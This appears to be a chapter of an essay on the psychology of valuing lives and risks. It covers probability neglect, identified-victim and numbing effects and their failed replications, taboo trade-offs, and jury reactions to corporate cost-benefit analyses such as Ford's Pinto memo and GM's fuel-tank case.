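The value *v* cancels, so the ratio should be the same for a shock as for a fine. It should be 99 for someone who weights probabilities at face value. Prospect theory, the best-known alternative to that assumption, allows extra weight for small probabilities, which would lower the ratio, but it still uses one set of weights for every outcome. One set of weights cannot produce both a ratio of 18 for the fine and 1.4 for the shock. Rottenstreich and Hsee conclude that the weight a person gives to a probability depends on how much feeling the outcome arouses.

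Besides emotion, easier arithmetic may explain why the people who faced the fine were more sensitive to probability. They could easily work out that 1% of $20 is 20 cents, whereas people who faced the shock had to put a price on it before they could take 1% of that.

Rottenstreich and Hsee also asked 40 people to choose between $50 and a kiss from their favourite film star. When the prize was certain, 35% chose the kiss. When they had only a 1% chance of winning the prize, 70% did, which fits the idea that people care less about probability when they have strong feelings about the outcome. *Many Labs 2* (Klein et al., 2018), a large project to repeat psychology experiments, gave 7,218 people the same choice. This time 51% chose the kiss when it was certain and 47% when it was unlikely, a small difference in the opposite direction.

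The large replication that failed was of the kiss experiment. A kiss is not a danger, so the failure doesn't refute the result for shocks, but it does count against the theory behind both experiments. FORRT's atlas of replications lists no other attempt to repeat the work, so the prices people put on avoiding a shock should be treated with more caution than they usually are.

Two other findings support the narrower claim that probability has little effect on how people feel about a risk. In experiments where people waited for a painful shock, their bodies reacted more strongly when they expected a more intense one, but the probability of getting it made no difference. In a study of risky investments, people adjusted the price they would pay when the chance of a loss changed, but the worry they reported stayed almost the same. Sunstein cites both as evidence of probability neglect. They are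 better evidence about feelings than about choices, because the investors did take account of the probabilities when setting a price.

### A tenfold cut in risk

In an experiment closer to real regulation, Sunstein asked 83 University of Chicago law students to state the most they would pay to eliminate a cancer risk from arsenic in drinking water. The risk was 1 in 100,000 for some and 1 in a million for others. Some also read that the cancer was "very gruesome and intensely painful". They chose from seven amounts, ranging from $0 to "$800 or more".

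| Description of the cancer | Risk of 1 in 100,000: mean (median) | Risk of 1 in a million: mean (median) |
|---|---|---|
| Plain | $194.44 ($100) | $71.25 ($25) |
| Vivid | $241.30 ($100) | $132.95 ($100) |

In a city of a million people who felt as the students with the vivid description did, better water filters that cut each resident's cancer risk from 1 in 100,000 to 1 in a million would reduce the expected number of cases from ten to one. Going by the means, residents would have paid $241 million to eliminate the ten cases, or $24 million per case, and would still pay $133 million to eliminate the last one. The amount they would pay for protection would fall by only 45%, even though the risk had fallen by 90%. Going by the medians, it would not fall at all, because the typical resident would pay $100 at either level of risk.

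A company could truthfully announce a 90% fall in residents' risk of cancer, and the residents could believe it, but their reaction would still depend mostly on what the cancer is like, which hasn't changed. A better safety record, for a water supply or a taxi fleet, changes only the probability of harm, so it does least to reassure people who picture the harm most vividly.

The experiment is weak evidence about the role of emotion. The mean price fell by 63% with the plain description and by 45% with the vivid one, but the difference was not statistically significant. Each group had only about 20 students, and the medians are crude because so few amounts were on offer. Zeckhauser and Sunstein (2009) add in *Overreaction to Fearsome Risks* that people pay a premium to bring any risk down to zero, whatever its size. All the students were paying to eliminate the risk, so that premium could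 explain part of the weak response to the size of the risk in every group. The results do support the conclusion that a tenfold difference in risk produces much less than a tenfold difference in price, even with the plain description.

People also neglect probability in studies that involve no emotion. Howard Kunreuther and colleagues, whose work Sunstein describes, found that people would pay about the same average insurance premium against risks of 1 in 100,000, 1 in a million and 1 in 10 million. Each person saw only one figure, and most people have no idea whether 1 in a million is small for a risk of its kind. Seeing two figures together doesn't fully solve the problem. In a survey about serious road injuries, people would pay only 20% more for a cut in risk three times as large.

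Some of what Sunstein calls neglect therefore occurs because fear keeps people from considering the probability, and some occurs because the number means nothing to them. A number that means nothing to people can also leave them too relaxed about a risk. In one study, people learned that the chance of dying in a car accident was 0.00000025 per trip, and 90% said they wouldn't wear a seat belt, even though that chance adds up to about 1 in 100 over 40,000 trips.

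Almost all of these prices come from hypothetical questions. Sunstein concedes that probability seems to matter more in markets, since car prices vary with the probability of serious injury. Some buyers evidently consider safety differences that most people would ignore in a survey.

### Neglect or a different objection

Sunstein uses probability neglect to argue against the view that ordinary people have a "rival rationality", in which control, choice and fairness matter as well as the death toll. He grants that people care about these things, sometimes for good reasons. But he thinks that when they worry far more than experts do about nuclear power, terrorism or sharks, it is in large part because they ignore how unlikely the harm is. If he is right, many people who seem to reject premise 2 have no considered objection to it and would accept the figures if they were calmer.

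Some carefully considered objections to a risk don't depend on its probability, so insensitivity to probability is weaker evidence than it seems that feeling guides people's reactions. Peter Sandman and colleagues compared reactions to radiation from nuclear waste with reactions to radon, a radioactive gas that seeps naturally out of the ground. At identical levels of risk, people found the waste much more threatening and were more willing to act against it. The difference was about as large as the effect of a 4,000-fold difference in risk. People also responded to the waste the same way whether the risk was 1 in 100,000 or 1 in a million.

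Sunstein counts this as probability neglect. But people put the waste there, whereas the radon occurs naturally. A resident who thinks a company had no right to bury waste near their home is objecting to the company's conduct, which is the same at either level of risk. That resident rejects premise 5, that it doesn't matter who or what causes a death, and may understand the probabilities perfectly well. The electric shock is harder to explain this way because nobody in the imagined experiment had done anything wrong, which makes the lack of a replication of the shock prices more unfortunate.

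## Named victims and large numbers

Schelling predicted that strangers would pay for one sick girl's operation and barely notice a rise in preventable hospital deaths. In a similar real case in 1987, the public gave more than $700,000 to "Baby Jessica", a child who had fallen into a well in Texas. Psychologists have drawn two claims from such cases. One is that an identified victim, known by name, face or story, moves people more than a statistic does. The other is that concern for each person weakens as the number of victims grows, an effect called psychic numbing.

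Both claims are relevant to premise 3, that more lives count for proportionally more, but either could be true without the other. Someone might give more to save a named child than an unnamed one, and also give ten times as much to save ten unnamed children as to save one unnamed child.

### One child's story

Small, Loewenstein and Slovic (2006) ran the best-known test of the first claim in *Sympathy and callousness*. They paid 121 people at a university in Pennsylvania $5 in one-dollar bills to fill in an unrelated survey, then gave each a letter asking for donations to Save the Children. Some letters had a photograph of Rokia, a seven-year-old girl in Mali who faced severe hunger, and promised that any money would go to her. Others gave statistics, such as the 11 million people in Ethiopia who needed food aid.

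Half of the participants first read a short lesson about this difference. It contrasted the money sent to Baby Jessica with the weak reaction to the thousands of children who would die in car accidents in the coming year. A later experiment with 159 people had no lesson, but some letters contained both Rokia's story and the statistics. These are the average donations.

| Letter | First experiment, no lesson | First experiment, after the lesson | Later experiment |
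|---|---|---|---|
| Rokia's story | $2.83 | $1.36 | $2.38 |
| Statistics | $1.17 | $1.26 | $1.14 |
| Both | not tested | not tested | $1.43 |

The lesson made people more consistent, but only by making them less generous to Rokia. Adding the statistics to her story had much the same effect. Participants might have taken the lesson as a hint that people give too much to children like Rokia. Small and colleagues tested this in another experiment, where some people read that statistics get *less* of a reaction rather than that individuals get *more*, but the wording made no difference.

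They argue that Rokia's story arouses sympathy, which deliberate thought then suppresses, whereas the statistics arouse little sympathy to begin with. In support of this, people who had just done arithmetic gave less to Rokia than people who had just written down their feelings about words such as "baby", while donations in response to the statistics were similar after either task. The evidence on sympathy itself is weaker. People who read about Rokia did not report significantly stronger feelings than people who read the statistics, but their feelings predicted their donations somewhat better, with a correlation of 0.55 compared with 0.33 to 0.39 in the other groups.

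The two letters differed in more than a name. One promised that a gift would change Rokia's life, while the other described the hunger of millions, which a gift of at most five dollars could barely reduce. *Explaining the "Identifiable Victim Effect"* (Jenni and Loewenstein, 1997) discusses four possible causes of the stronger response to named victims, including this difference in proportion. Rokia is the only victim in her letter, so helping her solves the whole problem as the letter presents it. Neither letter said how many people a dollar would save, so a donor who preferred Rokia hadn't necessarily valued one life above many.

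In *Helping a Victim or Helping the Victim*, Small and Loewenstein (2003) had already tried to isolate the effect of identifying a victim. In their laboratory game, some players lost their money, and luckier players could give them some of theirs. The givers knew a victim only by a number, and they gave more when the experimenters had already drawn it than when they were about to. In real appeals for Habitat for Humanity, a charity that builds houses, people gave more when the letter described a family that "has been selected" than one that "will be selected", though no donor learned which family it was. One family would get the house either way, so these experiments come closest to comparing a known life with a statistical one.

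In *The "identified victim" effect*, the psychologists Tehila Kogut and Ilana Ritov asked people to contribute towards treating either one sick child or a group of eight, with the same total sum needed in both cases. Some people were also shown names, ages and pictures. These details raised contributions considerably for the single child but had essentially no effect for the group. If that is right, a list of everyone who died on a city's roads would move people less than a portrait of one victim.

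### Repeating the experiments

Majumder, Tai and colleagues (2024), in *Revisiting the impact of singularity on the Identified Victim Effect*, repeated one of Kogut and Ritov's experiments with 2,003 Americans. The original had just over a hundred participants, all Israeli students. They measured effects by partial eta squared, the share of otherwise unexplained variation that a factor accounts for. The combined effect of having a single victim and identifying that victim was 0.062 in the original and 0.00 in the replication.

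One weakness of the replication was that people could pledge only up to an imaginary $5, and the average was already about $3, so a name had limited room to raise it. But when the children had Russian names and readers learned that they were Russian, the Americans pledged less than they did for children with no names. A name gives people information about a victim, and that information doesn't always make them more sympathetic.

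Other studies have had similar results. Majumder and colleagues cite a meta-analysis by Lee and Feeley (2016), which combined 41 effects from 22 experiments and found an average correlation of only 0.05 between identifying victims and helping them. Lee and Feeley found the effect reliable mainly under conditions similar to those of the Rokia letter, such as a photograph of a single poor child and a request for money. The studies with the most statistical power found almost no effect, including one with 12,802 participants and a correlation of 0.004.

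Donations in the first Rokia experiment had a standard deviation of about $2. With that much variation and two groups of equal size, a correlation of 0.05 corresponds to a difference of about 20 cents between the groups' average donations. The difference in the original experiment was $1.66.

Maier, Wong and Feldman then reanalysed the studies in the meta-analysis and found moderate evidence of publication bias, the tendency for studies that find an effect to be published more often. Correcting for it reduced the average correlation to 0.002, or less than one cent on the same scale. They also ran their own version of the Rokia experiment, which FORRT's entry on *Sympathy and callousness* lists as a failed replication. Its partial eta squared was .000, with a 95% confidence interval reaching only .003, compared with .06 in the original experiment.

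*Closer to Zero Does Not Mean Closer to the Truth* argues that their correction method pulls estimates towards zero, partly because it averages over models including one that assumes no effect, so a result near zero isn't by itself evidence that the effect is absent. An average can also hide real effects in some settings. These are good reasons not to rely on the 0.002 estimate, but the failed replications and the study of 12,802 people don't depend on the correction.

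Other recent studies suggest that naming a victim affects feelings more reliably than donations. In *Victim identifiability, number of victims, and unit asking in charitable giving*, a picture or description of a child made readers more emotional but no more willing to donate. In one of these studies, a letter from the parents of a child with cancer stirred more emotion than a description of the hospital's work but made readers less willing to give. *The elusive power of the individual victim* also found that appeals about one victim did no better than appeals about many.

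A named victim can attract large sums, as Baby Jessica did, but most never do, and adding a name and a face to an appeal probably makes little difference on average. The finding that teaching people about the bias towards named victims reduces giving to a named child is even less certain, because it depends on people favouring that child to begin with.

### Four thousand five hundred lives in two camps

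Premise 3 treats the value of saving lives as a straight line. If someone would give an amount *X* to save one life, then saving *N* lives is worth

*R* = *X* × *N*.

Dickert, Västfjäll and colleagues (2015), in *Scope insensitivity*, contrast this with a curve that flattens as the number grows,

*R* = *X* × *N*ᵇ,

where *b* is between 0 and 1. The table shows what happens when *X* is $100 and *b* is 0.5, which makes *N*ᵇ the square root of *N*.

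| Lives saved | Straight line | Flattening curve | Flattening curve, per life |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | $100 | $100 | $100 |
| 100 | $10,000 | $1,000 | $10 |
| 10,000 | $1,000,000 | $10,000 | $1 |

In *If I look at the mass I will never act*, Slovic asks why people ignore genocide and proposes a more extreme curve, on which the total response falls as the number of victims rises. With an exponent of −0.5, a person who would give $100 for one victim would give $10 in total for a hundred. *Compassion Fade* reports that feeling and giving were greatest for a single child, which fits a falling curve better than a flattening one.

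*Insensitivity to the Value of Human Life* (Fetherstonhaugh, Slovic and colleagues, 1996) describes a study that estimated an exponent of 0.32 for the relation between a war's death toll and how large it seems to people. At that exponent, a war that killed nine times as many people would seem about twice as large. The paper says three times, which would require an exponent of 0.5. When people saw the same deaths as a number per day instead of a number per war, the exponent rose to 0.99, so the perceived size grew almost in proportion to the number. This suggests that numbing to large death tolls is not a fixed limit on human sympathy, since presenting the deaths per day nearly removed it.

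If each additional death adds less to the felt loss, the same rescue should also seem less valuable in a larger disaster. Suppose that *N* deaths feel as bad as the square root of *N*, and that everyone in a refugee camp will die without help. Saving 4,500 people in a camp of 11,000 lowers the felt loss from 104.9 to 80.6, a drop of 24.3. Saving 4,500 in a camp of 250,000 lowers it from 500 to 495.5, a drop of 4.5. The first rescue would seem more than five times as valuable, though both save the same number of people.

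Fetherstonhaugh and colleagues used those camp sizes in an experiment with 54 students, who imagined that they were officials in a small developing country. Clean water would save 4,500 refugees with cholera in one camp or the other. The students compared each camp's water programme with a domestic programme for roads or jobs, rather than with the other camp's. On a scale from −6 to 6, they rated the small-camp programme 0.45 and the large-camp programme −0.20. When asked directly at the end, 44% said it was better to save lives in the smaller camp, 42% had no preference and 14% chose the larger one.

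Scarce water might start a riot in a large camp, or the refugees might soon catch cholera again, and either could be a sound reason to favour the smaller camp. Only one student mentioned riots. Seven mentioned infection, several of them as a reason to help the larger camp.

In the second experiment, 162 students considered sending a water-purification plane that would keep about 1,500 people alive each day. They rated its benefit at 6.46 out of 8 for small camps and 4.54 for large ones, and would have sent it to small camps 93% of the time and to large ones 59% of the time. These figures exclude students who wrongly thought the plane would save more people in a small camp.

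In *Numbing or sensitization*, Ziano, Xiao and colleagues (2021) repeated both experiments with 4,799 people in Britain and the United States. The second experiment's result replicated twice, with effect sizes (partial eta squared) of 0.62 and 0.24, compared with 0.55 in the original. The first experiment's result was reversed all three times, with people preferring to save lives in the larger camp.

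One difference between the experiments may explain this. In the first, students saw only the sizes of the camps, and they might reasonably have taken the bigger camp for the bigger emergency. In the second, they read that the plane would meet an extra 45% of a small camp's need for water but only an extra 2% of a large camp's. If this explanation is right, people judge a rescue by the proportion it saves when they are told it, and they aren't numb to large numbers as such. Ziano and colleagues consider several other explanations, including how people compare the options and whether they put their own country first.

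### Judging by the proportion saved

A third experiment in the original work also supports the proportion account. In it, 165 students set the minimum number of lives that a new treatment would have to save each year to deserve $10 million. About two-thirds required the treatment to save more lives when the disease killed more people. Their median answer was 9,000 lives for a disease that killed 15,000 people a year, and 100,000 for one that killed 290,000. Taken literally, they would pay at most $1,111 per life for the first disease and $100 per life for the second. Another 28% gave the same number for every disease, with a median of just 100 lives, or $100,000 per life.

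The same students then ranked three treatments side by side, knowing how many lives each would save. Only about 16% now ranked them by proportion, and the largest group went by the number of lives saved. Most of the apparent numbing disappeared when the comparison was easy.

People can agree that each life saved should count equally and still choose to save fewer lives. Dickert and colleagues showed 41 people in Vienna graphs of how the value of saving lives might change as the number saved grows. The value rose in a straight line, flattened out, or eventually fell. Most people preferred to distribute aid according to the straight line, in which every life adds the same value. But when the same people chose between feeding 102 of 115 starving people and feeding 105 of 247, about two-thirds chose to feed the 102. The experiment was small, and the options differed by only three lives. Some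 people may also have thought it worth giving up three lives to rescue almost a whole community, which Dickert and colleagues accept can be a legitimate aim.

The failed replication of the identified-victim effect gives some support to the second claim. Majumder and colleagues told people about a drug that cost $500,000 whether it saved one child or eight, and people pledged about the same for one as for eight. The $5 limit on pledges weakens this evidence, but a gift to the group would have done eight times as much good. *Helping one or helping many*, a meta-analysis of 41 studies with 13,259 participants, found that people tended to help less as the group of victims grew. The evidence for a fairly weak response to numbers is therefore stronger than the evidence for a special response to names, though people do not always show the collapse that Slovic describes.

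The flattening curve is hard to reconcile with the fear of disasters. The formula that some analysts proposed to account for that fear gives each death more weight when many people die at once, while the curve gives it less, and neither pattern matches premise 3. But researchers asked people about different things in the two lines of work. A person can dread a plane crash far more than a hundred separate car crashes and still, when asked to donate, give the same to eight sick children as to one.

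### The people a safer technology saves

If human taxi drivers in a city kill 20 people a year and driverless taxis would kill 5, switching prevents 15 expected deaths a year. At the end of the first year, newspapers can print photographs of the five people who died, but not of those who would have died under the old system, because nobody knows who they are, including the people themselves. Someone saved by an airbag can sometimes point to the wrecked car as evidence, but a car that brakes in time leaves no crash to report and no victim to identify.

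The 20 people who died under the old system also had names and families, so a newspaper that covered every death equally would print four times as many portraits before the switch as after it. The asymmetry appears when people judge the change, because they can identify the people it kills but know the people it saves only as a statistic. The same is true of any technology that prevents some deaths and causes others, even if it kills very few people.

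It is harder to say how much public resistance this causes. The experiments mostly measured donations to hungry or sick children, whom the donors had not harmed, and naming a child did little on average to raise donations. Anger may be more relevant than sympathy. Small and colleagues describe a 2005 experiment in which people felt angrier at identified wrongdoers than at unidentified ones and punished them more. After a fatal crash, a driverless-taxi company is easy to identify, and the public can hold it responsible for all five deaths. Responsibility for the 20 deaths would have been spread over many drivers, few of whom would have been known outside their own case.

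A company that can't identify the people it has saved can only report how many there were, and the effect of that number depends on what people compare it with. The 15 lives saved are 75% of the city's taxi deaths but a tiny share of the country's road deaths. If people judge by proportion, the taxis will seem very successful in the first comparison and hardly worthwhile in the second, although the number of lives saved is the same. Asking people about one person first may help. In several of the studies in *Victim identifiability, number of victims, and unit asking in charitable giving*, people were willing to donate more to a group of children if they had first considered what they would give to one child.

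## Weighing lives against money

A taxi company can nearly always make its cars a little safer by spending more. Suppose better sensors would prevent one more death a year at a cost of $50 million. The company will probably decline, and so set a limit on what it would pay to save a life. This is acceptable under Premise 4, by which lives may be weighed against each other and against cost. Many people will weigh one life against another if they must, but they think it wrong to weigh a life against money, and they often distrust anyone who does.

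*The Psychology of the Unthinkable* (Tetlock, Kristel and colleagues, 2000) attributes this reaction to sacred values, which a community treats as beyond comparison with ordinary goods such as money. These values needn't be religious. The paper's examples include racial equality for liberals and individual autonomy for libertarians. A taboo trade-off sets a sacred value against an ordinary one, such as a life against a sum of money, while a tragic trade-off is between two sacred values, such as one life and another.

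Communities differ in what they treat as taboo. In their first experiment, Tetlock and colleagues asked members of student political groups what people should be allowed to buy and sell. On a seven-point scale, outrage averaged 4.48 for things such as votes, body organs and adoption rights, and 2.68 for things such as food and houses. Trade in votes and organs outraged liberals, conservatives and socialists but hardly bothered the libertarians, though there were only 12 of them. Liberals were also more offended than conservatives by the idea of paying doctors and lawyers. An economist who is comfortable pricing a risk of death may belong to a community with fewer taboos than most.

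### A boy, a liver and a million dollars

In the second experiment, 228 people each read one of eight versions of a story about Robert, who managed health care at a large hospital. In half of the versions, Robert had to choose between paying $1 million for a liver transplant to save Johnny, a five-year-old, and spending the money on other things, such as better equipment and higher salaries to attract talented doctors. In the other half, the hospital had one liver, and Robert had to choose between giving it to Johnny and giving it to an equally sick six-year-old boy. In some versions Robert found the decision easy and made it quickly, and in others he found it very difficult and made it only after much thought.

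Participants rated Robert's decision on scales such as wise to foolish and moral to immoral. Tetlock and colleagues combined the ratings into an outrage score from 1 to 7, with these averages.

| Robert's options | His choice | Quick and easy | Slow and difficult |
|---|---|---|---|
| Johnny or $1 million | Johnny | 1.51 | 3.43 |
| Johnny or $1 million | The money | 5.14 | 5.71 |
| Johnny or another boy | Johnny | 4.43 | 3.05 |
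| Johnny or another boy | The other boy | 4.31 | 3.33 |

Thinking for a long time raised the average outrage from 3.23 to 4.48 when Robert had to choose between a boy and money, but lowered it from 4.37 to 3.18 when he had to choose between two boys.

The most surprising result is that participants were more than twice as outraged when Robert thought for a long time before saving Johnny as when he saved him at once, though most people would call saving Johnny the right thing to do. Participants also rated whether Robert should lose his job or be punished, and whether they would end a friendship with him. The combined score for those answers was 3.13 when he saved Johnny after long thought, almost as high as when he quickly chose the money (3.35).

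In the story about two boys, only Johnny had a name. People were about equally outraged whichever boy Robert saved, with average outrage of 3.72 when he saved Johnny and 3.81 when he saved the other boy. This fits the donation experiments, where naming a victim had a weak effect on average.

Fewer than 30 people read each version, so the individual averages are imprecise, but the opposite effects of long thought in the two stories are far too large to be due to chance. A bigger problem is that when Robert took a long time, he also found the decision difficult, so participants may have objected to his being tempted by the money and not to how long he took. The story also concerns a desperately ill child, whereas most safety spending buys small reductions in risk for unidentified people. Someone who would condemn Robert might accept a highway department's decision that a barrier costs too much.

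### Why the thinking itself offends

Tetlock and colleagues argue that some relationships depend on refusing to make certain comparisons. A mother who works out what sum she would take for her child has already failed as a mother, even if she then turns down every offer. In their words, "to compare is to destroy". On this view, Robert does wrong as soon as he compares Johnny's life with the money, and deliberating longer makes it worse. When he has to choose between two boys, he can't avoid a comparison, and taking his time shows that he understands how serious the choice is.

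Tetlock and colleagues think the difficulty of the choice only partly explains why people dislike weighing lives against money. Apples and oranges are also hard to compare, but shoppers choose between them all the time without feeling ashamed.

People may also treat Robert's hesitation as evidence about his character. An employer would be alarmed to learn that a cashier had thought for a week about stealing from the till, even if the cashier decided against it, because the next decision might be different. People could likewise object to Robert's hesitation because they want a hospital director who reliably saves children, even if they don't believe that a life is beyond comparison with money.

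Tetlock and colleagues suggest something similar in discussing another result. Participants who had read about the boy and the money were more willing to volunteer for an organ-donation campaign than those who had read about the two boys (4.88 compared with 4.06 on a seven-point scale). The researchers had predicted this as "moral cleansing", in which people who have merely thought about a taboo trade-off feel tainted and try to reaffirm their values. But the experiment can't separate this motive from others. Participants may also have worried that Robert's decision had been a close call, or concluded that hospitals needed more help to treat dying children.

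*What's bad is easy* (Lichtenstein, Gregory and Irwin, 2007) later examined how much of the reaction comes from feeling. The researchers gave 248 people, mostly students, short descriptions of controversial plans. In one, a car company declined to recall a model because repairs would cost a lot for the number of lives saved. In another, it declined because lawsuits over the deaths would cost less than the recall. Across all the plans, affect explained taboo responses better than considerations such as complexity or lack of information did. Participants also had to name the smallest saving for which they would approve of a plan they disliked. The researchers concluded that these sums expressed an attitude rather than a real valuation. Jurors may do much the same when they have to express their opinion of a company in dollars.

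Whether a choice looks taboo also depends on how someone describes it. Robert's $1 million would have bought equipment and attracted doctors, which would presumably have saved other patients. If the story had mentioned those patients, he would have faced a tragic trade-off between Johnny and them. In *Thinking the Unthinkable* (2003), Tetlock reports that people often go along with a taboo trade-off once they hear it described as tragic or routine. A health minister who says that a drug is too expensive invites outrage. She has a better chance of a hearing if she defends the same budget by saying that the money would save more patients elsewhere.

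Describing the choice as one between patients is honest only if the money would go to the other patients. If a hospital rejects a transplant to pay its shareholders a larger dividend, it is trading a life for money, however it describes the decision. People who are quick to suspect a taboo trade-off may therefore have reasonable doubts about where the money is going, and more talk about scarce resources won't resolve them.

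### What Ford calculated

The best-known taboo trade-off in business is the one Ford supposedly made over the Pinto, a cheap small car of the 1970s. In 1972, a Pinto that had stopped on a freeway was hit from behind and caught fire, killing the driver and seriously injuring a 13-year-old passenger, Richard Grimshaw. A jury awarded $125 million in punitive damages, which are meant to punish the defendant and are added to the victims' compensation. The award was later cut to $3.5 million, according to *Pricing Lives for Corporate Risk Decisions* (Viscusi, 2015).

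In the popular version of the story, Ford worked out that letting its customers burn and paying their families would be cheaper than an $11 repair. The source of the story is an internal memo, whose figures appear in Mother Jones' *Benefits and Costs Relating to Fuel Leakage Associated with the Static Rollover* (1977). A change to fuel systems would prevent 180 deaths by burning, 180 serious burn injuries and the loss of 2,100 vehicles. Ford valued these benefits at

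180 × $200,000 + 180 × $67,000 + 2,100 × $700 ≈ $49.5 million.

The change would cost $11 for each of 12.5 million vehicles, or $137.5 million, so the costs were nearly three times the benefits.

The law professor Gary Schwartz corrected the popular version in *The Myth of the Ford Pinto Case* (1991). Ford had prepared the analysis for the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration, the federal car safety regulator, which was considering a new rule. The analysis dealt with fuel leaks in cars that roll over, while Grimshaw's Pinto was hit from behind. The 12.5 million vehicles were a year's sales of cars and light trucks for the whole American market. Ford estimated the costs and benefits to society and did not estimate what it would have to pay in lawsuits.

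Viscusi writes that Ford based the $200,000 on typical court awards, but Schwartz traces it to the safety agency's estimate of what a road death cost society. That estimate was $200,725, mostly for lost earnings, with $10,000 for the victim's pain and suffering and $900 for the funeral.

The memo is therefore poor evidence that Ford traded its customers' lives for profit. Lee and Ermann (1999) go further in *Pinto 'madness' as a flawed landmark narrative*, arguing that nobody at Ford ever decided to market an unsafe car. In their account, the Pinto was a routine product of separate departments. These arguments don't show that the fuel tank was well designed. Schwartz found that the Pinto had a fairly ordinary overall death rate for a small car of its time, but a worse record for fires after rear-end crashes.

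The $200,000 value of a life is the weakest part of the analysis because it omits almost all of what people would pay to stay alive. If Ford's other figures were right, the change would have been worth making at any value above about $689,000 per life. That is within the range implied by the pay of the Air Force pilots Jack Carlson studied. If Ford had valued lives by the pay people accept for risking them, the decision would have been close instead of clearly against the rule.

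### The verdict against General Motors

In 1999 a Los Angeles jury made an even larger award. A speeding drunk driver had hit a 1979 Chevrolet Malibu from behind, and Patricia Anderson, her four children and a family friend suffered severe burns. The jury ordered General Motors (GM) to pay them $107.6 million in compensation and $4.8 billion in punitive damages. The judge later reduced the punitive damages to about $1.1 billion.

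The plaintiffs relied on a 1973 memo that an engineer, Edward Ivey, wrote for GM. Ivey also valued a death at $200,000, though he wrote that "a human fatality is really beyond value, subjectively". He calculated that preventing every fire fed by leaking fuel would be worth $2.20 per new car. The plaintiffs said that GM could have removed the danger to the Andersons by moving the fuel tank, at a cost of $8.59 per car.

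Viscusi argues that GM's mistake was to put too low a value on lives. By the time of the trial, economists typically estimated the value of a statistical life at about $7 million, or 35 times Ivey's figure. Multiplying $2.20 by 35 gives a benefit of $77 per car from moving the tank. But the $7 million is in 2000 dollars, and consumer prices had nearly quadrupled since Ivey wrote. Adjusting for inflation reduces the benefit to about $20 per car, which is still more than twice the cost.

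The jurors could therefore have condemned GM on economic grounds while fully accepting premise 4. But at least some seem to have objected for a different reason. "We're just like numbers, I feel, to them," one told a reporter, adding that it was wrong to treat people as statistics. A larger number in Ivey's memo wouldn't have resolved that complaint. Another juror said nobody had shown the car to be as safe as GM could have made it, a standard that no car on the road meets.

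Viscusi thinks that carmakers learned from such verdicts to stop analysing safety. His example is GM's 2014 recall of cars with faulty ignition switches. GM had told staff in a memo to avoid words such as "defect", "safety" and "deathtrap", and Viscusi found no sign that the company had ever compared the value of the lives at risk with the cost of a repair. The comparison would have favoured a recall. GM counted 13 deaths, which at the official value of $9.1 million each came to $118 million, while a recall would have cost about $100 million. By early 2015, the administrator of the victims' compensation fund had accepted claims for 50 deaths.

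If Viscusi is right, juries that punish companies for weighing lives against money can cause more deaths. He concedes that nobody knows whether GM stayed silent because it feared lawsuits, and a company might discourage talk of defects for less respectable reasons.

### An experiment with mock jurors

Viscusi (2000), in *Corporate Risk Analysis*, tested how much a company's analysis itself affects jurors by giving 489 people eligible for jury service different versions of the same case. Real verdicts can't isolate that effect, because jurors also hear about the crash, the injuries and everything else the company did. In the test case, a car company could have prevented ten expected deaths by changing a vehicle's electrical design for $40 million, or $400 per vehicle. It didn't make the change, and people died. The courts had already awarded $800,000 in compensation, and the company had since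 fixed the design. Participants read standard jury instructions, then said whether they would award punitive damages and how much.

In one version of the experiment, the company had done no analysis because it didn't believe the risk was significant. In another, it had compared the cost with the lives at stake, valuing each life at $800,000. In a third, it had valued each life at $3 million, as the federal safety agency did at the time. Viscusi (2002), in *Punitive Damages*, then reported a second experiment that tested two more versions, each with over a hundred people. These are the results as Viscusi summarised them in 2015.

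| What the company did | Share favouring punitive damages | Median award |
|---|---|---|
| No analysis | 85% | $1 million |
| Valued a life at $800,000 | about the same | $3.5 million |
| Valued a life at $3 million | no lower | $10 million |
| Ignored an engineer's analysis | 89% | $3 million |
| Explained how its analyses had improved safety | 76% | $1 million |

(The summary of the first experiment published in 2000 differs slightly, and has the analyses making punitive damages more common as well as larger.)

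A company that followed government practice and valued lives at almost four times as much faced a median award nearly three times as high. Viscusi attributes this to anchoring, the tendency to stay close to a number one has just seen. Jurors who want a company to take safety more seriously have to name a sum it will notice, so they start from the company's own value for a life and go higher. The median award was 4.4 times the company's value in one version and 3.3 times in the other, which fits this explanation fairly well.

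Anchoring doesn't easily explain why the median award rose from $1 million to $3.5 million when the company had done an analysis at all. Participants saw the $800,000 figure in both versions, since it was also the compensation the families had received. The award went up when the company used that figure to decide whether preventing deaths was worth the money. Tetlock's account predicts this, because a company that calculates has thought about the trade-off for longer than one that doesn't.

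The results for the last version in the table also fit Tetlock's account. Participants read that similar analyses had led the company to strengthen its doors and improve stability, and that it had rejected this change in favour of others that "might save more lives at less cost". The company was now weighing lives at least partly against other lives, and the median award fell back to $1 million. But participants had also learned that the company had a good safety record, which could have made them more lenient without changing their view of the trade-off. Three in four still wanted punitive damages.

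Viscusi regards the awards as a mistake because the change would have cost $4 million per life saved, and the government valued a life at $3 million. But he gives $7 million as the typical estimate by economists at the time. By that standard, the company should have made the change, and the mock jurors were right to fault it. They probably didn't reach that view by comparing the two figures, and it would still be harsh to call a company reckless for using the government's number.

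### Bias or a different idea of blame

Viscusi attributes part of the jurors' reaction to hindsight bias, the tendency to think after an event that it was more predictable than it was. A juror who has just heard about a death compares one lost life with a $400 part and forgets the 100,000 vehicles that would have needed it.

The psychologist Robert MacCoun, in *The costs and benefits of letting juries punish corporations*, accepts Viscusi's results but doubts that hindsight explains them. Viscusi varied the company's reasons for not spending the money, but everyone in the experiment knew that people had died, so hindsight can't explain why some versions led to larger awards than others. Viscusi also had no evidence that participants who read about an analysis thought the accident had been more likely. MacCoun suggests that the reaction may come partly from bias and partly from a conflict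 between risk analysis and ordinary ideas of justice and blame. Jurors who react because of that conflict understand the company's reasoning but reject premise 4.

The versions also differed in what the company knew. The company that did no analysis thought the risk was small, while the one that did an analysis expected ten deaths and went ahead. People are usually more blameworthy, in both law and ordinary morality, for harm they foresaw, and jurors from an earlier case about fires in GM trucks repeatedly told reporters that the company "knew". The $3 million award against the company that ignored its engineer's study supports this explanation, because that company had the numbers and didn't use them. Although blaming a company for what it knew is easy to defend in a single case, doing so as a general practice rewards companies for not finding out how dangerous their products are.

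Other critics doubt that such experiments reveal much about real juries. *Juries, Hindsight, and Punitive Damage Awards* (Lempert, 1999) discusses a different study, in which Viscusi and the psychologist Reid Hastie asked people about a railroad accident, but several of its points also apply here. The participants answered alone, whereas jurors discuss a case and may correct one another. Lempert also argues that punitive damages exist mainly to punish immoral conduct. If he is right, an award that makes no sense as a way of managing risk isn't necessarily a mistake.

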